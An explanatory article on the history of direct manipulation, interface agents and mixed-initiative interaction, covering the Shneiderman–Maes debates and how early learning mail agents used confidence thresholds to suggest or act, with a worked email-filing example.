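# When software should act, ask or wait: direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed-initiative interaction

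## What do direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed-initiative interaction mean?

Direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed-initiative interaction are ways of dividing work between a person and software. In direct manipulation, the user acts on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and sees each effect at once. An interface agent is a program that learns a user's preferences, or is told them, and then acts within software on the user's behalf. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the software may start an action, ask a question or take over part of the task. In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction argued over whether to work on direct manipulation or agents, and some proposed mixed-initiative interaction as a way to combine the two.

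### Direct manipulation

The term "direct manipulation" comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He had noticed that users loved a few programs but put up with or disliked most. His 1983 paper *Direct Manipulation* described what the well-loved programs had in common. The thing the user cares about stays visible on the screen. The user works on it with physical actions, such as moving a pointer or pressing a labelled button, instead of typing commands in an exact syntax, as older programs required. Each action is small, fast and easy to reverse.

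Shneiderman's first example was text editing. Line editors, which were then common, showed one line at a time, and a user who wanted to move up six lines typed UP 6. Display editors showed a whole page, and the user pressed an arrow key until the cursor reached the right spot. Many also had an UNDO command, which made people less afraid of wrecking a file. His favourite example was driving. The driver turns the wheel left, the car goes left, and the changing view through the windshield shows how much to correct. Shneiderman asked his readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, then typing another command to find out where the car was. He thought many office programs of the time worked at that level.

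He cited one measurement, by a researcher named Roberts, who found that editing took about half as long with a display editor as with a line editor. Much of the rest of his evidence came from conversations with enthusiasts, and he acknowledged that not everyone shared their feelings.

Under direct manipulation, the machine can still do most of the work, as two examples from Shneiderman's list show. Visicalc, an early spreadsheet, recalculates every dependent figure when the user changes one. Some industrial robots repeat a spray-painting job after an operator has guided the arm through it once. In both cases, a person starts the machine and knows roughly what it will do.

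Shneiderman described these programs but did not fully explain why they feel direct. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, offered an explanation based on mental effort. A user has to cross two gaps. The "gulf of execution" lies between what the user wants and the actions that the system accepts. The "gulf of evaluation" lies between what the system displays and what the user needs to know to judge whether the action worked. The wider the gulfs, the more thinking it takes to cross them, and the less direct the program feels. For example, an old command-line system lists files by printing their names, but the user can't act on the printed names directly and has to type a new command to do anything to a file. When the screen shows the files as objects, the user can point at one and act on it.

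Hutchins and colleagues also distinguished two ways of thinking about an interface. In one, the interface is a conversation. The user describes what should happen, and an intermediary carries it out in a world the user doesn't see. In the other, the interface is itself a model world in which the user acts. Most interfaces up to then had followed the conversation model. Hutchins and colleagues saw the appeal of the model world, but also its drawbacks. They asked why direct manipulation can sometimes seem so tedious, and they acknowledged that language allows abstraction. A user can refer to four hundred messages in one sentence, including some that have yet to arrive, but can drag only what is under the pointer.

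The definition of direct manipulation is imprecise. Wixon and Good (1987), in *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, pointed out that supposedly direct programs hide many objects behind menus and scrolling, and that real products mix styles. Shneiderman used MacWrite, an early Macintosh word processor, as an example of menus, although it could equally have been an example of direct manipulation. The definition also depends on the phrase "object of interest", which, as *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) points out, none of the key publications defined. So the label fits parts of a program better than whole programs. This makes programs harder to classify cleanly, but it allows for an agent working inside an otherwise direct interface.

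### Interface agents and delegation

The idea of the software assistant is at least as old as direct manipulation, and some of the same people contributed to both. In his 1970 book *The Architecture Machine*, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT imagined a computer that would get to know a particular designer and work as their partner. Shneiderman's list of direct manipulation systems includes one for browsing data by zooming across a map with a joystick, and its developers credited the basic idea to Negroponte.

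Alan Kay also had ties to both direct manipulation and agents. He had studied with Ivan Sutherland, who created Sketchpad, the 1963 drawing program that Hutchins and colleagues treat as the first landmark of direct manipulation. In *User Interface* (1989), Kay contrasted tools with agents. As Parry summarises the contrast in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, people have extended their reach partly by making tools, which they manipulate, and partly by getting others to work toward their goals, which is management. A person using a hammer sees the nail move at every blow, while a manager sets a goal, leaves the work to someone else and judges by the result. Kay called the software version of this kind of delegation "indirect management".

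Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, turned the idea into a programme of research. Her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* defined interface agents as programs that use artificial intelligence to give a user active help with computer-based tasks. In a passage reproduced in Elon University's collection of predictions, she objected that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task explicitly and monitor every event. She was thinking of untrained people facing a growing volume of mail and news, though a trained person with a few files might find this work tolerable. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 *Scientific American* article, she concluded that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation", in which the user hands a task to an agent and leaves it to decide the details.

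The popular image of such an agent was a butler. Apple's 1987 video about an imaginary computer, the Knowledge Navigator, showed the agent as a helpful young man in a bow tie, as Shneiderman recalled ten years later in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. But an agent doesn't need a face or voice. Shneiderman's category also included programs that silently rearrange a menu based on a model of the user's habits.

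In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts suggested that direct manipulation encourages people to think of the computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant. They wondered which one users would come to prefer.

### One email, filed three ways

Suppose a plumber's invoice arrives by email, and its owner keeps one folder for the house and another for taxes.

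To file the message by hand, the owner drags it onto the House folder. It disappears from the inbox and appears in the folder, and dragging it back reverses the move, so mistakes are easy to see and fix. (By 1983, researchers at IBM had proposed a similar office system, with icons for mailboxes and file cabinets.) The drawback of filing by hand is that the owner has to make a small decision and drag the message every time.

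With an agent, the owner does nothing. The agent has recorded where the last few hundred messages went, finds that this one resembles earlier repair bills, and moves it into House before the owner opens the mailbox. In the terms of Hutchins and colleagues, the gulf of execution has almost disappeared because the owner had nothing to express, but the gulf of evaluation may well have widened. The owner never saw the message move, and if it should have gone under Tax, they may not discover the mistake until the tax return is due.

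A program can also combine the two methods. The inbox and folders stay on the screen, and the owner can still drag messages into folders. The program shows a House button beside the invoice, and one click files the message. It moves newsletters, which it has never misfiled, without a click and leaves a line with an undo link at the top of the inbox. When a message could go in either folder, it asks the owner which to use. Whenever the owner drags a message to an unexpected place, the program gains an example to learn from.

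### Mixed initiative

Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970 and to Jaime Carbonell, a researcher at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Carbonell had built SCHOLAR, a program that quizzed students about the geography of South America. In other teaching programs of the time, a teacher typed in every question in advance, along with the right answers and the wrong ones to expect, and the student could only respond. SCHOLAR stored its geography as a network of linked facts, which it could use to compose its own questions and to answer the student's. Carbonell's account in Naval Research Reviews (1971) used "mixed-initiative dialogue" to mean that either side could ask a question and the other would answer it.

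In one session, dated 29 April 1970, SCHOLAR marked a student wrong for putting the area of Brazil at 2.5 million square miles, then asked him whether a statement about the size of Paraguay was correct. Instead of answering, he asked for the area of Brazil. SCHOLAR gave the figure, about 3.6 million, and sent him back to the question he had skipped. When he later skipped another question to ask about Peru, the program offered to switch to a question-and-answer mode, and he accepted. After he had asked about several countries, it offered to switch back. It also timed him and told him when he was too slow.

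Carbonell applied mixed initiative to questions, but by 1999 the term covered work of any kind. That year Marti Hearst edited a set of essays on the subject for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, after Shneiderman and Maes (1997) had debated direct manipulation versus agents at two conferences. Her introduction, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. This definition is hard to dispute but also hard to build from, because a designer still has to work out what each party does best and which time is appropriate. Jiang and Arkin found that researchers had still not agreed on a definition by 2015. People can disagree even about who holds the initiative at a given moment, according to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*.

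James Allen of the University of Rochester made the idea more tractable in one of the 1999 essays by sorting it into four levels, which Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational Information Seeking*, list in their survey of conversational search. Each gives the software more room than the one before. The mail program can illustrate all of them:

1. *Unsolicited reporting.* The program may volunteer information but leaves the task alone. As the owner files the invoice, it mentions that the House folder already holds a bill with the same number.
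2. *Subdialogue initiation.* The program may open a short side conversation, usually to clear something up, and then returns the lead to the user. The owner types "put this with the others", and the program asks whether that means House or Tax.
3. *Fixed subtask initiation.* Certain jobs belong to the program by prior arrangement, and it carries them out on its own initiative. It files every newsletter, and the owner files everything else.
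4. *Negotiated mixed initiative.* The two work out who leads as they go along. The program finds the owner halfway through a backlog of three hundred messages and offers to take the bills. The owner agrees, except for the plumber's, which are in dispute.

People can take the initiative in these ways too. A caller who tells an automated pizza line what size they want before the program asks is doing unsolicited reporting. SCHOLAR's student started a subdialogue when he broke off to ask about Brazil. The program's offer to change modes was a crude form of negotiation, in which the student could answer only yes or no.

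Allen and his colleagues built TRAINS, a system that helped a person plan rail shipments through conversation. Saarland University's *Mixed initiative* describes the initiative in one TRAINS dialogue as shared but not freely mixed. The person and the system divide the work, with the person in charge of the larger goals and the system working out the details. The system cannot propose a new goal, but it can warn that the current one may have run into trouble.

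The levels describe what a program is free to do. They do not tell it what to do at the moment the plumber's invoice arrives, when it has a fair idea of where the message belongs and no certainty. At that moment it has three options:

- It can act, and move the message.
- It can ask, and put a question to the owner before doing anything.
- It can wait, which means leaving the message where it is, either for good or until a better moment.

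If the program acts on a wrong guess, the owner has to notice the mistake and undo it. If it asks, it interrupts the owner, even when the answer turns out to be obvious. If it waits, the owner has to do work that the program could have done. The best choice depends on how likely the program's guess is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and how busy the owner is. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a way to calculate which option is best.

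## What did Shneiderman and Maes disagree about?

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes disagreed about whether software should act on its own estimate of what a person wants, and about who is responsible for the result when that estimate is wrong. They debated publicly twice in 1997, at conferences on intelligent user interfaces (IUI) in January and human-computer interaction (CHI) in March. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

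Shneiderman had more evidence to draw on than Maes, because he could point to working direct manipulation products that people already used every day. CHI 97's press release on the March debate, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), acknowledged that successful agents were "very rare today". Maes had to argue mostly from prototypes and from where she thought computing was going.

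### Shneiderman's displays

Shneiderman opened with videos of his laboratory's work, including one of FilmFinder, a program that helped users choose a film without predicting which ones they would like. It showed about 1,500 films as dots, with the year of release along the bottom, popularity in video rentals up the side and a colour for each type of film. The user could drag a slider to remove films above a certain length, or press a button to keep only dramas, and the dots changed within a tenth of a second. When fewer than 25 remained, their titles appeared, and clicking one brought up a description and the cast.

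A version of the same software displayed the records of 4,700 young offenders for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. Each dot stood for one person, and its position showed the person's age and how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The department's rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases than expected had taken longer. The display also showed odd yellow lines. Shneiderman's team suspected a bug until they clicked on the dots and realized that the lines were drug busts. The people in them came from the same county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same charge, possession of narcotics. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything that an eye can pick up in a tenth of a second.

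The drug busts support his point well, because nobody had thought to ask about them. The late cases support it less, because the department had already written down the 25-day rule, and a very simple program could have warned officials on day 20 without waiting for someone to check the display. The argument is also weaker against software that searches for unusual patterns without a list of what to look for.

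Maes replied that Shneiderman had chosen cases that suited his approach. His users were professionals, and their data came in tidy records that could be plotted on two axes. She said her own users might spend only a couple of hours a week on the Web, which nobody had organised, and she doubted that anyone could draw a useful picture of it. Someone in the audience told Shneiderman that his lovely displays were beside the point, because agent researchers wanted good displays too, and that he needed to give examples of agents doing harm. Another person asked what the displays offered to people who could not see them. Shneiderman called the concern legitimate and said that blind users are often good at navigating by spatial layout, but he did not explain how that would work with thousands of dots.

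Shneiderman's case against agents was about predictability, and he argued it most fully in the paper he published that year. If a program makes a surprising change, he wrote, the user has to stop and work out what happened, and may not know how to undo it or what the program will do next. Even occasional surprises put people off, and he cited pilots who switch off automatic systems and people who never trust their video recorder to tape a programme. He thought having the software ask first didn't fully solve the problem, because the question could itself break the user's concentration. He also doubted that software could easily work out people's intentions.

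Shneiderman complained that there was little evidence that models of the user worked. He had better evidence for his own approach. In tests, people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house hunters than with natural language queries. But the tests don't show how either program would compare with one that had learned its user's tastes.

### Maes's case for delegation

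Maes said that an agent differs from ordinary software in four ways. It is personalised, because it knows one user's habits and interests. It is proactive, because it makes suggestions or takes actions that the user did not request. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does something else. It is also adaptive, so it follows the user's interests as they change. She avoided the terms "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent", which she thought caused even more confusion than "agent" alone.

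These features don't have to come together. One of her group's projects, Kasbah, was a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months. The agent haggled without supervision, but it didn't have to guess what its owner wanted. Another project, Letizia, watched someone browse the Web and looked ahead for pages they might like, so it constantly had to guess what they wanted. Shneiderman's doubts about reading people's intentions therefore apply to Letizia but hardly to Kasbah.

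Maes had three reasons for thinking that people would need agents:

- Computers had changed. Twenty years earlier, a file stayed where its owner had put it. Now the screen was a window onto a network that changed constantly and had no overall order.
- Users had changed too. Most had once been professionals, but the new ones were consumers who couldn't program a video recorder.
- People had more to keep track of. When anyone has too much work, she said, they eventually have to hand some of it to somebody else.

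The first two reasons show that people needed help, but a clearer interface might also have helped them. The third is harder for a defender of direct manipulation to answer, because an expert with excellent tools still runs out of time. For example, Maes said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. She wanted someone else to do the job, and she didn't mind losing control over the details as long as they did it reasonably well.

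Shneiderman never answered this directly, but he gave his own car example. A driver turns the key and presses the accelerator, and algorithms under the hood adjust the engine to the temperature and the fuel mixture. He did not object to software that adapts this way, because the car still does what the driver expects.

A better reply to Maes is that the mechanic works on request. The owner brings the car in, explains what is wrong and can check afterwards whether it runs. The mechanic doesn't study the owner's driving and then replace the brakes without being asked. So the example strongly supports letting people hand over jobs of their choosing. It gives much weaker support to the proactive part of Maes's definition, where the software decides that there is a job to do.

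### Do agents make people passive?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, objected more broadly, calling the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). Some of his reasons were practical. He argued that advertisers would learn to bribe or hack the agents that chose what people saw, and that an agent would have only a crude model of its user. For example, it would infer from an interest in Balinese ritual that the person liked travel, and offer a travel game show.

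He was angriest about the effect he expected agents to have on their users, which he described in five steps. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart. They start to think of it as a person, and then of themselves as something like a computer. They begin to keep within the program's categories without noticing what they have lost. An agent makes this worse because it contains a model of the user, who unconsciously starts to behave in ways that fit the model. The agent then seems clever only because the user has become simpler.

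Lanier's evidence was weak. He told readers to watch how people with a Newton, Apple's handheld computer, contorted themselves to make it look smart. But people also adapt themselves to paper forms, and he had no measurements to show that agents make the problem worse. He gave a stronger example in a shorter essay, *My Problem with Agents*, where he wrote that many people already arrange their lives to look good to the crude databases behind credit ratings. But anyone who needs a loan has a reason to do this, even if they don't believe the database is intelligent. That suggests that the power an institution gives to a score matters more than whether anyone calls the software an agent.

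In the debate, Maes partly accepted the charge that agents make people dumb. She said she would never learn about cars if she never fixed her own, but she was content with that as long as she could call a breakdown service. She was more careful in a January 1998 interview with the online magazine Edge. People had lost their skill at mental arithmetic by using pocket calculators, she said, and agents would have similar effects. She would happily stop keeping track of the milk in her fridge, but she said an agent that picked all of someone's news articles could give them tunnel vision. Her group had built a personalised newspaper in two versions. One contained only the articles that the agent selected. Maes recommended the other, which kept the whole paper and highlighted the agent's choices, so the reader could still come across something unexpected.

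Highlighting reduces the risk that people will read too narrow a range of news, but a reader who trusts the highlights too much may still skip everything else. Maes and Lanier expected the word "agent" to have opposite effects on this trust. Maes told Edge that the word reminds people that something else is doing the job and may do it differently than they would. Lanier thought it encouraged people to stop checking. Either could be right, and an experiment could have helped to settle the question, but neither offered one.

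Part of their disagreement was about definitions. Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit what an agent did, but he thought such a program would no longer be an agent, because nothing autonomous would remain. Maes was already advising designers to make the agent's model of the user available to the user. By Lanier's definition, a program that fully followed her advice might not have been an agent.

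### Faces and voices

Shneiderman came to the debate ready to attack human-like characters. He listed commercial failures, including chatty bank machines and Microsoft's Bob, which put cartoon helpers on the screen. He said such characters deceive users and take away their sense of having done the work themselves. He also read out an old passage in which Maes had imagined agents as living entities on the screen with animated expressions.

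Maes answered that the passage came from separate research on characters in virtual worlds. She agreed that the most successful software agents were nearly invisible. Her example was Firefly, a website that recommended entertainment based on the tastes of similar people. Shneiderman had searched the site for its agents and found only that the company used to be called Agents, Inc. Maes said the site did have an agent, which tracked each user's preferences and made recommendations.

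Shneiderman and Maes had little left to dispute about faces, but an audience member then raised speech. He said research at Stanford had shown that people can't help treating a computer as human once it talks. Shneiderman did not expect speech to become a generally usable tool, because speaking takes up short-term memory that people need for solving problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. He also considered natural language a commercial failure, since several products that accepted typed English had disappeared. Maes agreed with much of this, partly because speech systems often couldn't understand her accent.

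Conversation with software has turned out to be far more useful than either Shneiderman or Maes expected. The host of a recent Masters of Scale podcast episode, *What humans get (and don't get) from AI*, described the chatbot as the standard interface for AI. But Shneiderman's worry about people treating software as a person remains, and Maes is now one of the researchers studying it. On the podcast, she described an experiment with OpenAI in which about a thousand people used chatbots for a month. The heaviest users tended to become lonelier, see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot. Lonely people may also choose to talk to chatbots for longer, which weakens the evidence that heavy use caused these changes.

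### Who answers for an agent's errors?

Shneiderman stressed responsibility in the debate, at one point saying the word three times in a row. He thought people can take responsibility for what a computer does if they can see what is happening and start each action themselves, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermined this. He had collected newspaper articles that blamed computers for failures that he attributed to programmers or operators. He also thought agent designers avoided the subject and seldom gave users a way to monitor what an agent was doing.

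In her closing statement, Maes said that people should indeed take responsibility for their agents, and that she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents. In her written statement for the March debate, however, she looked forward to people no longer "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes". That statement appears in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), which sets out both sides' positions. The two views are compatible if an agent's owner is like a manager, who is responsible for choosing and instructing an employee but doesn't approve everything the employee does. But a manager can also ask the employee what happened, and an agent's owner needs some equivalent. Maes accepted this when she said that users must be able to understand and control their agents.

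Maes predicted in a 1995 WIRED interview that people would question who was responsible when, for example, an agent bought something its owner didn't want. Reece Rogers quotes the interview in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*

An accident at the March debate illustrates the question of responsibility. Maes had teased Shneiderman about his autofocus camera, which she suggested was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event. It focused on whatever was in a small central area, but Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage as a whole, so it focused on a poster in the background. Almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman thought he was partly responsible because he hadn't explained the camera. Wexelblat might also be partly responsible as the person using it, and perhaps the manufacturer too, for giving so little feedback.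 Blaming only the programmer or only the operator would therefore be too simple. So would Maes's answer that people should take responsibility for their own agents, since Shneiderman owned the camera but Wexelblat was using it.

Someone in the audience asked how the two positions applied to medical systems and cockpits, where decisions are urgent. Maes said that she had deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting web pages. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right, but that a great many useful jobs didn't require it.

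This is a sensible limit, and it makes her position much easier to defend. It also means that her early successes are weak evidence about agents whose mistakes have serious consequences. The consequences varied even among her own projects. A bad suggestion from Letizia wasted a few seconds, but a Kasbah agent that made a bad deal lost somebody money.

Shneiderman drew on research on nuclear control rooms and aircraft to answer the same question. He said that operators who aren't sure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. People under such pressure can do only what they have rehearsed. He wanted these systems to be simple and thoroughly tested, with well-trained users, but he didn't ask for the automation to be removed. Designers have to deal with operators turning off helpful systems whether or not those systems are called agents.

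### How far they converged

Maes's position had changed considerably by the time of the debates. In 1995 she had told WIRED, as reproduced by Elon University, that agents were the only solution to the complexity of the online world and that better interfaces wouldn't be enough. Her written statement for CHI still held that direct manipulation would have to give way to delegation. On stage, however, she said that agents complemented direct manipulation and were not an alternative to it. An agent works with an application much as a person does, so the application still needs a good interface, and the user must be able to bypass the agent. She suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would learn what someone liked and highlight parts of the display, for evenings when they would rather relax than adjust sliders.

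Shneiderman was delighted with what he called "the new Pattie" and said that he was ready to collaborate with her. He offered to "concede half a point" by accepting that software could adapt freely beneath the surface, provided that the interface remained predictable. When someone saves a file, for instance, the computer makes complicated decisions about where to put the pieces on the disk, but the person simply gets the file back. He was willing to view Firefly's recommendation methods the same way. When an audience member asked whether the field would end up with a "Shneider-Maes", Maes said that they had both changed.

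The half point applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Saving a file gives the same result wherever the computer stores the pieces. A recommendation program, however, changes what the user sees, so two people who open the same page get different films. If the program also makes suggestions unprompted, as Maes wanted, then it adapts in the visible part of the interface, which Shneiderman wanted to be predictable. Maes's highlighted FilmFinder would be a reasonable compromise, because every film stays in place and the user can ignore the highlights, but it would not cover an agent that acts while nobody is watching.

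They still disagreed about how software should find out what people want. Shneiderman wanted users to state their intentions by choosing from things they could see. For repetitive jobs, they could record the steps once and have the computer replay them. He also wanted more elaborate control panels that would let people set up complex processes themselves. Maes thought that many people would never do this, and that software should learn from watching them and sometimes take the initiative.

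When a questioner asked Shneiderman what he disliked about agents, he said the idea limited designers' imagination and let them avoid working on the interface. He then pleaded for studies of real users doing real tasks. This was good advice for both him and Maes, since neither described, in the published excerpts, a test that compared an agent with a direct manipulation interface on the same job.

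### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

The argument has continued for almost thirty years. Microsoft Research (2017) listed both Shneiderman and Maes on a CHI panel about "powerful tools" and closer integration between people and computers. In a later panel, *Designing AI to Work with or for People*, Wang, Maes and colleagues asked whether AI should be a "supertool" or a collaborator. The organisers of UIST, a conference on user interface technology, then scheduled Shneiderman and Maes for a keynote debate on 4 November 2026. They wrote in their announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), that neither side had won in practice. Direct manipulation still underlay touchscreens and creative tools, and Maes's agents had arrived under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots.

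Shneiderman (2026) still wants control panels. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, a short paper dated 30 April, he objected to the blank box in which people type requests to ChatGPT and similar systems, because it gives them little idea of what they could ask for. He wrote that ChatGPT has 25 built-in writing styles, but most users don't know about them. In his design, users type a request and also choose from lists of goals, styles, tones and formats. Someone asking for a story could tick "fiction", "humorous" and "dialog" without having to think of those options. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations.

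Shneiderman now accepts natural language as a way to begin, a substantial change from 1997. The rest of the design follows his old position, with software that adapts beneath an interface that shows people their choices. He believes the design would encourage people to take on more ambitious tasks, but the paper doesn't test this. His examples of successful control panels include restaurant, airline and hotel booking sites, where the designer knows nearly all the choices in advance. Anticipating the choices is much harder for a system that people can ask for anything.

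The paper also includes an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information. Shneiderman had written to him that any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)", and that calling computers agents had led people to think of them as human. Shah agreed that the systems have no agency, but he thought that "just a tool" might understate the practical stakes. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he wrote, nor does it reduce their motivation to learn or blur who is accountable. He thought AI systems do all three because companies deploy them as if they had agency.

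This resembles Lanier's old argument, and Shneiderman could accept most of it, since he has always said that the wrong metaphor does damage. Shah liked the word "supertool" and wished he had used it. They disagree about whether calling something a tool makes its effects on the user easier to overlook. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that was useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt. Such a competition would be more informative than another argument about names.

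A small experiment gives Shneiderman some support. Chasins (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, reported on 18 people who edited programs with a system that offered both direct manipulation and natural language. When they could use either, they made only 6.14% of their edits in natural language. Direct manipulation helped them break up the task and work in small steps. However, the system was a variant of one designed for direct manipulation, and a count of edits doesn't show how much each edit accomplished. The participants were also watching the program as they changed it, and people who want to hand over a long job and leave have different needs.

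Other researchers have stopped treating the two approaches as rivals. Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu organised a workshop at the 2025 IUI conference on combining agents with direct manipulation. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)* (2025), they argued that better algorithms alone would not fix language models' false statements and unpredictable output, and that users also needed better mixed-initiative interfaces. Henry Lieberman had built Letizia and was in the audience in 1997.

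Maes is still optimistic about agents but unhappy with how companies build them. When Rogers called her for WIRED in January 2025, she said that "extremely naive" engineers were optimising the systems technically and neglecting their users. Agents were still easy to trick, and users trusted their answers when they shouldn't. She feared that this recklessness could cause another AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, though none had arrived by late 2026. Her complaint closely resembles the one Shneiderman made about agent researchers in 1997.

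Maes has also become more doubtful about the companies that deploy these systems. In 1998, an Edge interviewer suggested that businesses would use agents to collect and sell personal information. Maes described a proposed technical standard that would keep the information under the user's control, and denied that she was being naive. She later said on the Masters of Scale podcast that her group had known recommendation systems could narrow people's interests and had advised designers to include unfamiliar things, but that companies that depended on advertising then used the technology to show people whatever they were likely to click on. Lanier had predicted in 1995 that advertisers would seek control of the agents. He expected them to hack or bribe their way in, but in Maes's account the companies that ran the systems already had an incentive to serve advertisers.

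Maes still supports software that takes the initiative. On the same podcast she described glasses that could recognize the box of cookies the wearer was looking at and warn them, without being asked, that it contained traces of peanut. Her group is also developing wearable devices for older people, which might tell someone that they have already taken their medication. In 1997 she had defended agents by choosing tasks where a mistake would do little harm, but a device that fails to detect peanuts, or wrongly tells someone that they have taken their pills, could put them in hospital.

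## How did the first learning agents decide whether to suggest or to act?

The first learning interface agents calculated their confidence in a prediction and compared it with two thresholds that the user had set. In their 1993 paper *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and her colleague Robyn Kozierok described two agents they had built: a "mail clerk" that sorted email and a calendar manager that answered meeting invitations. If an agent's confidence passed the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested an action. If its confidence also passed the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking.

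Maes and Kozierok wanted agents to learn because they saw problems with the two existing ways of building them. In the first, users wrote the rules themselves, as in the mail system Oval, but they had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and update it when their habits changed. In the second, engineers supplied the knowledge in advance, as in UCEgo, which advised people on using UNIX. This took a huge amount of work, and the resulting agent didn't adapt to individual users.

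An agent could learn only if its user's behaviour was repetitive. Learning was most worthwhile when people's habits differed, because if everyone filed their mail the same way, engineers might do better to program that method in from the start.

### From stored cases to a prediction

The agent watched the user work and stored each situation with the action the user took. The mail clerk described a situation by features such as the sender, the people copied in, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had replied. The calendar agent used 32 features covering the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule for that day and week. The programmers chose all of these features by hand.

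When a new situation arose, the agent looked for the most similar ones in its memory, usually the nearest five. It didn't turn its examples into general rules. This method is called memory-based learning, and it depends on a good measure of similarity, which the agent worked out from the user's past behaviour in two ways:

- It gave each feature a weight according to how well that feature's current value had predicted the user's actions. If mail from one sender nearly always went into the same folder, the sender counted heavily when that person wrote again.
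- It treated two values as close if the user had tended to respond to them in the same way. Two senders with nothing else in common would be close if the user filed mail from both in the same folder.

To get the distance between two situations, the agent multiplied the difference on each feature by the feature's weight and added up the results.

Take the plumber's invoice again, with invented numbers and only two features. The sender has a weight of 0.8, because the owner has almost always filed the plumber's mail under House. The subject, "Invoice", has a weight of 0.5, because invoices have gone into both House and Tax. These are the five nearest messages in the agent's memory:

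| Stored message | Sender difference | Subject difference | Distance | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician, "Invoice" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | House |
| Plumber, "Quote" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | House |
| Plumber, "Visit on Tuesday" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | House |
| Accountant, "Invoice" | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Tax |
| Accountant, "Receipts" | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Tax |

The agent then scores each folder by adding up 1/distance for every message that went there, so closer messages count for more. House scores 1/0.2 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.5 = 9.5 and Tax scores 1/0.8 + 1/1.0 = 2.25, so the agent predicts House.

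### How confidence was calculated

The score picks the action, but a separate formula decides how confident the agent is. Scanned copies of the original papers garble this formula. The definitions printed beside it suggest the following reconstruction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/m

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case that supports the prediction, and n₁ is the number of nearby cases that support it. Similarly, d₂ is the distance to the nearest case with a different action, and n₂ is the number of nearby cases with different actions. The agent consults m cases in total, which is five here. A case counts as nearby only if its distance is below a fixed maximum. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

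For the invoice, the nearest of the three House messages is at 0.2, and the nearest of the two Tax messages is at 0.8. The confidence is (1 − 0.067/0.4) × 5/5, or about 0.83. It would be lower if the Tax messages were closer or more numerous, or if some of the five messages were too far away to count. The last condition keeps an inexperienced agent cautious.

The agent calculated its confidence from distances and counts, not from a success rate, so a confidence of 0.83 did not mean that the agent was right 83% of the time. Users couldn't know what a threshold of 0.8 meant without seeing how the agent had performed at that level. Maes and Kozierok planned to show them a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with the confidence of each, to help them choose sensible thresholds.

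### The tell-me and do-it thresholds

Suppose the owner has set the tell-me threshold for filing at 0.4 and the do-it threshold at 0.9. With a confidence of 0.83, the agent suggests filing the invoice in House and leaves the decision to the owner. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) described Maxims, a mail agent from Maes's group that showed its recommended actions in an extra column beside the messages. If the owner lowered the do-it threshold to 0.8, the agent would file the invoice itself. The agent kept a list of everything it had done this way, which the owner could ask to see at any time.

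Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse. A user might let the agent file mail at a confidence of 0.8 but require 0.99 before it deleted any. This was a simple way to account for how serious a mistake would be, but users had to work out the right numbers themselves. Horvitz later derived thresholds from the value of each possible outcome.

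Some of the group's agents, such as Letizia and Firefly, didn't need a do-it threshold because they only made suggestions. HOMR, the music recommender that became Firefly, also looked for nearest neighbours, but these were people who had given similar answers to a survey.

The mail and calendar agents were weakest when two actions seemed about equally good. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, gave an example of an owner who files mail from David Fleming in a David folder and mail about the hockey pool in a Hockey folder. When David Fleming writes about the hockey pool, the David folder scores 2.272 and the Hockey folder 2.201 with their numbers. The reconstructed formula gives a confidence of only about 0.04, so the agent suggests neither folder, although it has narrowed the choice to two.

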